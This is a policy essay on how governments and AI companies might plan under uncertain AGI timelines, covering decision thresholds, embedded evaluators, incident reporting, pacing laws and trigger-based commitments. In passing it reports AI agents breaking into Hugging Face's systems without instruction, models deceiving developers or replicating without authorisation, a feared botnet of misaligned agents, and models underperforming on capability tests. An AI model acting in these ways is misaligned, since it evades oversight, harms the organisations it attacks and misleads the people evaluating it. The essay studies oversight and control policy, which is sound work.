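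In a forum reply, one reader objected that long timelines have shortened mainly in the technology circles Toner knows. The reader said that a room full of computational physicists, asked two months earlier whether AI could soon replace them, had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may have known little about the latest AI, the reader acknowledged, but people in technology may know just as little about physics. This is a fair point about who has changed their mind, but it gives planners little reason to side with the physicists, who were guessing about a field outside their own.

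Ord draws two lessons for governments from this uncertainty. First, they shouldn't plan only for AGI in 2045 just because experts can't rule that date out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. Second, governments shouldn't wait for the experts to agree, because that probably won't happen until AGI is imminent, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

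Ord wants governments to hedge by preparing for early AGI somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. But he suspects that people who already work full-time on AI risk may be betting on early dates instead of hedging, and may be neglecting work that needs five years or more. A book, for instance, takes about five years from plan to influence. Ord gives a 20% chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so he thinks a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts that chance at 60%, it keeps only 40%, and a book that was only slightly better than the writer's other options is no longer worth writing.

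One reply is that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work that takes a long time is no use if AGI comes early. That is true of a tested emergency plan, but less true of a law written around today's companies. Ord notes that by 2035 a burst bubble may have eliminated the leading firms, and US export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry.

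Google DeepMind's safety researchers also plan for uncertain dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including AGI before 2030, and calls for an "anytime" approach to safety, one that developers could put in place if AGI came soon. The idea is to do the slow part of the work beforehand, so that the rest takes months. Cutting a measure's lead time from four years to one helps a planner as much as a three-year delay in AGI would.

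### Too early or too late

Suppose a safeguard costs €100 million and would prevent €1 billion of harm if AGI arrived while it was needed (both figures are invented). The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of AGI arriving in that period is above 10%, because the expected harm it prevents is then more than €100 million. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent.

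A planner weighing the two views above passes a 10% threshold for acting if she gives the near view more than about a 9% chance of being right. She can therefore have reason to act even if she thinks the near view is very probably wrong. If the safeguard cost €200 million, the threshold would be 20%. She would then act if she gave the near view a 30% chance, which makes the combined probability 21.5%, but not if she gave it a 10% chance, which makes it 10.5%.

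For a slow measure, she should compare starting now with starting in, say, three years, rather than with never starting. An early start might cost her only an extra €30 million, for three more years of salaries and for redoing work that has gone out of date. The threshold is then 3%, to be compared with the chances in the middle column of the forecasters' table. All three forecasters should start now, even the far one, whose figure is 4%. If the extra cost is €60 million, the threshold is 6% and the far forecaster should wait.

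Sarma and colleagues present the usual argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, and the case against it, without choosing between them. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and researchers directed and checked it.) The harm could be severe if AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, whereas if it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that are useful anyway.

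However, rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, or stop people from using AI to defend themselves against attacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. The report also warns that the argument from asymmetry, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending on precaution.

That warning affects the calculation because anyone who leaves out a rule's hidden costs will set the threshold too low. If a €100 million licensing scheme also discourages €300 million worth of useful products, the true threshold is 40%, and readers who hold either view should not support the scheme. The hidden costs of a testing laboratory are probably small because it forbids nothing.

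### When waiting is worth more

A planner above the threshold may still do better to wait if she will soon learn something that could change her decision. If the €100 million safeguard in the earlier example has a 20% chance of being needed, her expected gain from starting now is 0.20 × €1,000 million − €100 million, or €100 million.

Suppose she would know for certain whether it will be needed after waiting one more year. She would then pay for it only in the 20% of cases where it is, at an expected cost of €20 million. But the lost year would make her too late in a share q of those cases, so her expected gain in millions of euros is 200 × (1 − q) − 20. Waiting is the better choice if q is below 40%.

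That is the best case for waiting, since no year of news will settle the question completely. If the news is too vague to change her decision to build the safeguard, she gains nothing from waiting and still risks being late. The news in 2027 should be more informative than usual, because several forecasts come due. Waiting also helps only if she acts on what she learns. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and that policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these milestones. A government that has ignored such signals before has reason to doubt that it will act on the next one.

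Expecting rapid progress can be a reason to postpone large commitments. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can install an AI system fully now, run a small trial, or wait. The prospect of better AI makes the technology more attractive but can make full installation today less attractive, especially if the installed system is hard to upgrade. A trial helps if its lessons carry over to the later system. The company should install the system fully now if it would learn a lot from full use or if full use would already earn it a lot.

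The model is about companies buying software, but a regulator faces a similar problem. Detailed rules for the AI of 2026 may not fit the AI of 2029. A small inspection team would cost far less than a full licensing system, and what it learned would still be useful in 2029. So a planner who expects fast progress should start small rather than do nothing.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning about a technology by waiting, which delays its benefits, from learning by using more of it, which risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can take back. The paper proposes a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. Among the rules the paper considers, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how learning will happen. It also doesn't require anyone to predict the year AGI will arrive.

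### What extra time buys

These calculations all assume that people would use the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. Gan, an economist, models the period from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take 18 months at full speed. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI below about 1% a month and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

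In Gan's example, without further safety research the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all the company's computing power, this would take 17.2 months. The company has at most 30 months (18 + 12), so safety research must be at least 57% (17.2 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months and the regulator can't keep both promises. The actual requirement is stricter because the company also needs computing power to develop the model.

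Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which many experts would reject. But the general point doesn't depend on those figures. One extra year could make AI much safer or hardly safer at all, and the regulator has to write the rules before finding out which.

If timelines are overstated and AGI arrives in 2035 rather than 2029, safety researchers gain six years. But much of that gain would disappear if governments and donors heard that the timelines were all hype and cut the researchers' funding.

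### Whether governments should rely on such sums

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics. They argue that we have no past cases or reliable theory for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI, so the probabilities are guesses.

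The guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Track records don't help much, because it is almost impossible to detect that a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two perfect forecasters, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which one was better.

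They also argue that a democratic government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a number nobody can justify is not an explanation. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would definitely burden some people to prevent a speculative harm to everyone.

Their objection is strongest where the possible harm is largest. If the planner puts the harm her €100 million safeguard would prevent at €1 trillion instead of €1 billion, the threshold drops from 10% to 0.01%. Almost any risk would pass that test, and nobody can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% one.

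This objection is weaker against calculations about dates. AGI forecasts are also unreliable, but forecasters can check their methods against nearer milestones, which they can't do for extinction. The decision often doesn't need a precise number. If the threshold for acting is 10%, a 20% chance and a 50% chance lead to the same decision. A government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide. If it doesn't build the €100 million safeguard, it is acting as if the chance were below 10%, and it owes the public an explanation for that too.

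## Which preparations depend on the date of AGI and which do not

The date of AGI matters little for preparations that existing AI already justifies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, governments had good reason to want prompt reports of such incidents, whether AGI was two years away or forty. The date matters a lot when most of a preparation's benefit comes from controlling systems that nobody has built. A law that slows AI research, for instance, delays useful products now to gain time before a danger that may be distant.

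### Measures that today's AI already justifies

| Measure | Who backs it | If AGI comes late | If AGI comes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Governments learn whether the companies' claims are true | Evaluators who know the systems are already in place |
| Compulsory incident reports | California, by law; Amodei | Regulators build up a record of ordinary failures | Small escapes give warning of a large one |
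| Whistleblower protection | California, by law | Staff can reveal that the AGI story is hollow | Staff can reveal a hidden danger |
| Security | OpenAI and Anthropic | Fewer thefts and break-ins | Thieves find it harder to copy a dangerous model |
| Resilience | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Hospitals and power grids cope better with ordinary attacks | They cope better with AI attacks, up to a point |

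In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) and a set of rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

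Sceptics of short timelines have at least as much reason as believers to want outsiders to see the companies' real figures, because those outsiders are the people most likely to notice if the companies exaggerate.

The two camps disagree more about who should give the evaluators their power. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he says, so an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

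Amodei has since proposed an answer to the first objection, but the problem of pay remains. He now wants a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, and tests by the government or licensed outsiders who could block a model's release or even its training, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*.

Companies can also refuse voluntary access at any time. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Three months later, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told the House of Commons in a written answer, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before release. Both can be true because the institute tests the models that companies choose to submit.

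The argument over incident reports is mostly about what counts as an incident. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident. But an escape that injures nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the July break-in met that test. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government in September what reporting rules, if any, it had for such incidents, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to ask AI companies whether they would accept compulsory reports of deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited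 to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

People who believe in short AGI timelines and people who doubt them both want whistleblowers to come forward, but with different information. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It wouldn't cover someone in the finance department who learns that the board privately expects AGI in 2045. US securities law might protect that employee if the company has misled its investors. Sceptics therefore have as much reason to care about securities law as about any AI bill.

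Security depends on the date a little more. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require AI developers, firms that host models, and users to secure their own systems. OpenAI also wants defenders to have advanced AI, which it sells. Some of the faults the paper lists, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, are decades old and worth fixing whatever the date of AGI. The case for guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, depends more on the date. If AI stays roughly as capable as it is now, the theft of a model is mainly a commercial loss, and the public has less reason to pay for preventing it.

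Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. For example, a hospital with tested backups might be able to run for a week without its network. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. People who expect superintelligence soon can agree that it is neglected but still think it won't be enough, since a hospital's backups won't stop an AI that can outplan everyone defending against it. Sceptics can therefore make resilience the core of their policy, while someone like Daniel Kokotajlo can see it only as a way to gain time.

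An unusually wide range of people support legal liability. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold the industry responsible for harms. Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. But a court can award damages only after the harm, so liability is of little use in a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to sue.

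### Measures that make most sense if AGI is near

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing how quickly AI capabilities improve. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by the break-in at Hugging Face, because more capable agents that were equally misaligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

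He also said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act coherently or deceive anyone. Using a pause to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

By this reasoning, the case for a slowdown depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is twenty years away and will work on quite different principles, today's models may turn out to be the bacteria. That objection applies less to Amodei's fear of a botnet, which requires agents only somewhat more capable than those of July.

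*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for a US law. Besides evaluators, tests and risk assessments, Amodei wants two measures that would directly slow development. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

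Parekh notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new leading model every 120 days (an invented figure) and uses each one to build the next. The 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, and the legally required wait by at most 50 to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

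A waiting period of this kind could appeal to its critics, because it burdens a company only to the extent that recursive self-improvement is real. If they are right that AI contributes little to AI research, a company loses little by doing without the newest model for 90 days.

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold lies or how a company would pass. Such a limit may not bind anyone for decades if superintelligence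 is far off, but if it is close, the limit's effect depends on the threshold and pass criteria that OpenAI hasn't yet defined.

Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. If AGI is distant, users get some better models a couple of months late. If it is very near, six weeks is better than nothing, but it is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei says would help.

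The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The date matters much less for the ban on superintelligence than for the pause and the ban on precursors. Forbidding superintelligence gives up nothing if nobody can build it before 2060. The pause and the ban on precursors would take effect at once, so if timelines are overstated, the country would give up useful systems for years without avoiding much danger. If timelines are understated, this is the only proposal of the four that would stop a US company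 outright, though it wouldn't bind a Chinese one.

Amodei rejects that approach. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What slowing down costs the companies

Sceptics distrusted Anthropic's warnings before the company slowed anything. When it warned in June that AI might soon improve itself, the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big companies were all boarding a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he saw no real cause for concern, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

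Karpf's criticism is harder to answer because he thinks Amodei is sincere. He argues that Anthropic is winning the race and is asking the government to require everyone to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the two November announcements came less than two weeks after those shares began trading. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on news of it, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8%, to $98.85. The shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is hard to square with Amodei's description of the delay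 as "very substantial". Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or to help it in Washington.

A company that delays loses some of its lead unless its rivals have to delay too. Suppose Anthropic is thirteen weeks ahead of its nearest rival. Waiting six weeks alone would cut its lead to seven weeks, but it would keep all thirteen if a law made everyone wait six weeks. So the voluntary delay is better evidence that Amodei is sincere than his request for legislation, which would protect the leader's advantage.

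That assumes the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a sham pause announced this publicly, which is a fair point if staff feel safe enough to speak.

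Anthropic seems to be giving up more by transferring staff. Dozens of technical employees had already left its main capability teams for safety and security work. Several of the most senior people are among the more than 100 now following, a figure also reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Moving 100 researchers brings a company little more publicity than moving ten, but its capability teams lose the work of all 100. Some of the safety work will also improve the product, which offsets part of the loss.

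A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop by itself. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. But OpenAI can make the same calculation with the names swapped, so both companies continue, even if both think the chance would be 90% if everyone went slowly (my figure, not his). That is a respectable argument for a law, whether or not the law also benefits the leading company. Amodei says that companies would need government support for some forms of coordination because private agreements are legally difficult.

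Mowshowitz, who criticizes Anthropic from the opposite side, thinks the safety standard it wants others to copy is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company is still racing even if it does so to set a good example. The voluntary steps seem to be a real but modest sacrifice, and the proposed laws would burden Anthropic less than they would burden a company trying to catch up.

### Commitments with a trigger

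A trigger-based commitment is a measure agreed in advance that takes effect when somebody observes a stated capability or event. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may still be able to agree on such a commitment. A sceptic who expects not to need it for thirty years can sign the same one as a believer who expects to need it within months.

A usable one has to settle what to measure, who measures it, what result counts, what follows, and what happens if the test breaks down. Here is an invented example:

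1. *Test.* Two outside organisations each keep their own secret set of 100 AI research tasks, each of which takes a skilled researcher about a week.
2. *Trigger.* The model completes at least 50 tasks in both sets.
3. *Consequence.* For 90 days, the developer may not use the model to improve its successor. During that time it must show a regulator that it can monitor the model and shut it down.
4. *Default.* If the developer refuses access, or the tasks leak, the regulator treats the trigger as having fired.

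The second organisation is there to reduce false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of completing at least 50 tasks in one set by luck, but only about a 3% chance in both. A model with a true rate of 60% would still pass both about 97% of the time. The testers would also need to see training records, because a company could train a model to do badly on these tasks, or the model might perform below its ability without being trained to.

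The default matters because tests become too easy as models improve. When this happened to Anthropic's own tests in February, the company relied on its staff survey instead. Under a rule like this one, a model that easily passed the test would have set off the trigger.

A trigger can also be an event, such as "an AI system breaks into another organisation's computers without instructions to do so". That trigger would have been met in July, without the need for a benchmark or a forecast. The drawback is that something has to go wrong first. A capability trigger can be met earlier, and should be met early enough for people to finish the preparations it starts.

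OpenAI already has a trigger of the first kind. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra "may meet" that level, and described stronger security and monitoring. This shows that a capability threshold can change what a company does. It also shows the weakness of a threshold that the company applies to itself, since "may meet" doesn't settle whether Astra has reached it.

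Anthropic's January deadline is vaguer still. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the company could delay training further "if we are not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei did not say how much progress would be enough, so Anthropic can start training on any day in January, or not start at all, without breaking its word.

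OpenAI has tried to provide a common standard by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Most companies disclose less. But a lawmaker would still need to know what level of perplexity is dangerous, and OpenAI takes the measurements itself.

### The figures Parliament asked for

Even a precise trigger fails if only the company can see whether it has fired. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company a week to hand over the text or explain each redaction.

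Anthropic refused. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* with one reason for all the redactions, which was that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She also said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

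Byrne replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that White's answer strengthened the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

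Byrne's argument is stronger than White's. A rival can't copy a method it never sees, so White's reason justifies withholding the evidence from the public much more than from a committee that promises confidentiality. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, and few MPs could interpret the figures without help (METR itself found many of them ambiguous). Both problems are reasons to give the evidence to a public body with secure rooms and technical staff, such as the AI Security Institute. A Commons committee can formally demand papers, but it has little power to make a company based in California comply.

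While the company withholds its evidence, sceptics can't expose any weakness in it, and believers can't use it to persuade anyone, however strong it is. A government that had tied a law to a doubling of research speed would have to take the company's word for whether the law applied.

The British government doesn't seem to be pressing the matter with Washington. When the Conservative MP David Reed asked whether ministers had talked to their American counterparts about Anthropic's pause or US powers to halt AI development, Elmore mentioned neither subject in his reply. The meeting he cited took place three weeks before Anthropic announced the pause.

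### How company language reached the US Senate

Lawmakers who lack the evidence tend to rely on the people who have it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three themes that company witnesses used and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead.

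Timelines lose their caveats when people repeat them, as other claims about AI do. In the clearest example, Altman told the senators that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable" of it. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", turning a claim about a possible future into a description of the technology.

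The belief that nobody can stop AI had a more direct effect on policy. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and he knew that some experts wanted a pause. He dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under that approach, rules would apply to a hiring tool, but developers wouldn't need permission to train a more powerful model.

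Leach's evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is thinner. One example is the phrase "the genie is out of the bottle", which an Nvidia executive used at the third hearing, but Senator Cory Booker had already used it at the first. Some of the enthusiasm came from outside the companies, such as Berkeley professor Stuart Russell's valuation of AGI at $14 quadrillion. Leach's witness figures also conflict. By one count, ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but the study gives the number who testified as 21, which would make industry's share slightly less than half.

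Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider rules that would slow development or limit the companies' power, which goes too far. At the first hearing Altman proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models, and that September Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body. Congress never passed it, but two senators had put a company head's suggestion into a plan within four months, which is arguably a better example of company influence than the genie.

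### What each side fears from a mistake

Sceptics fear three kinds of damage if governments prepare for an AGI that doesn't come. First, officials would neglect people whom AI already harms. Leach mentions older Americans who lose money to automated scams and Black communities that suffer more of the technology's environmental harm. Because a legislature can hold only so many hearings, one on superintelligence takes the place of one on scams.

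Their second fear is that the rules would entrench the companies that asked for them, because small developers would find it harder to afford compliance. The companies are also close to the officials who would write the rules. In her letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

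The third is lost credibility. By Amodei's own figures, the period covered by his botnet warning ends by September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, critics will call it another failed prediction, and officials may ignore the next warning, which could be accurate. Amodei might have been right about the danger, and safeguards might have prevented it, but that would be very hard to prove. People still argue about whether computers survived the year 2000 because programmers fixed them or because there was never much to fix.

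Believers answer that all this damage is repairable. A legislature can amend a bad licensing law, and a forecaster can tolerate ridicule. But if AGI comes early and nobody has working safeguards, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. They also think some present harms and future dangers call for the same remedies, since the security that keeps criminals out of a hospital's computers would also hinder a runaway AI.

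People who expect a lot from AI have more reason to want a slowdown, but they also have more to lose from one. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slowing AI by a year could delay those cures by up to a year, and many people would die waiting. A sceptic who expects little from AI sees no need for a slowdown, but would also give up the least by accepting one.

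Legislators could limit the damage from a false alarm by giving rules an expiry date. A speed limit passed in 2027, for example, would lapse in 2031 unless they renewed it. This should appeal to sceptics, because the companies and officials who benefit from a rule will otherwise defend it long after the reason for it has gone. But 2031 falls in the middle of the period that believers worry about, and by then the companies could have much more money to lobby against renewal.
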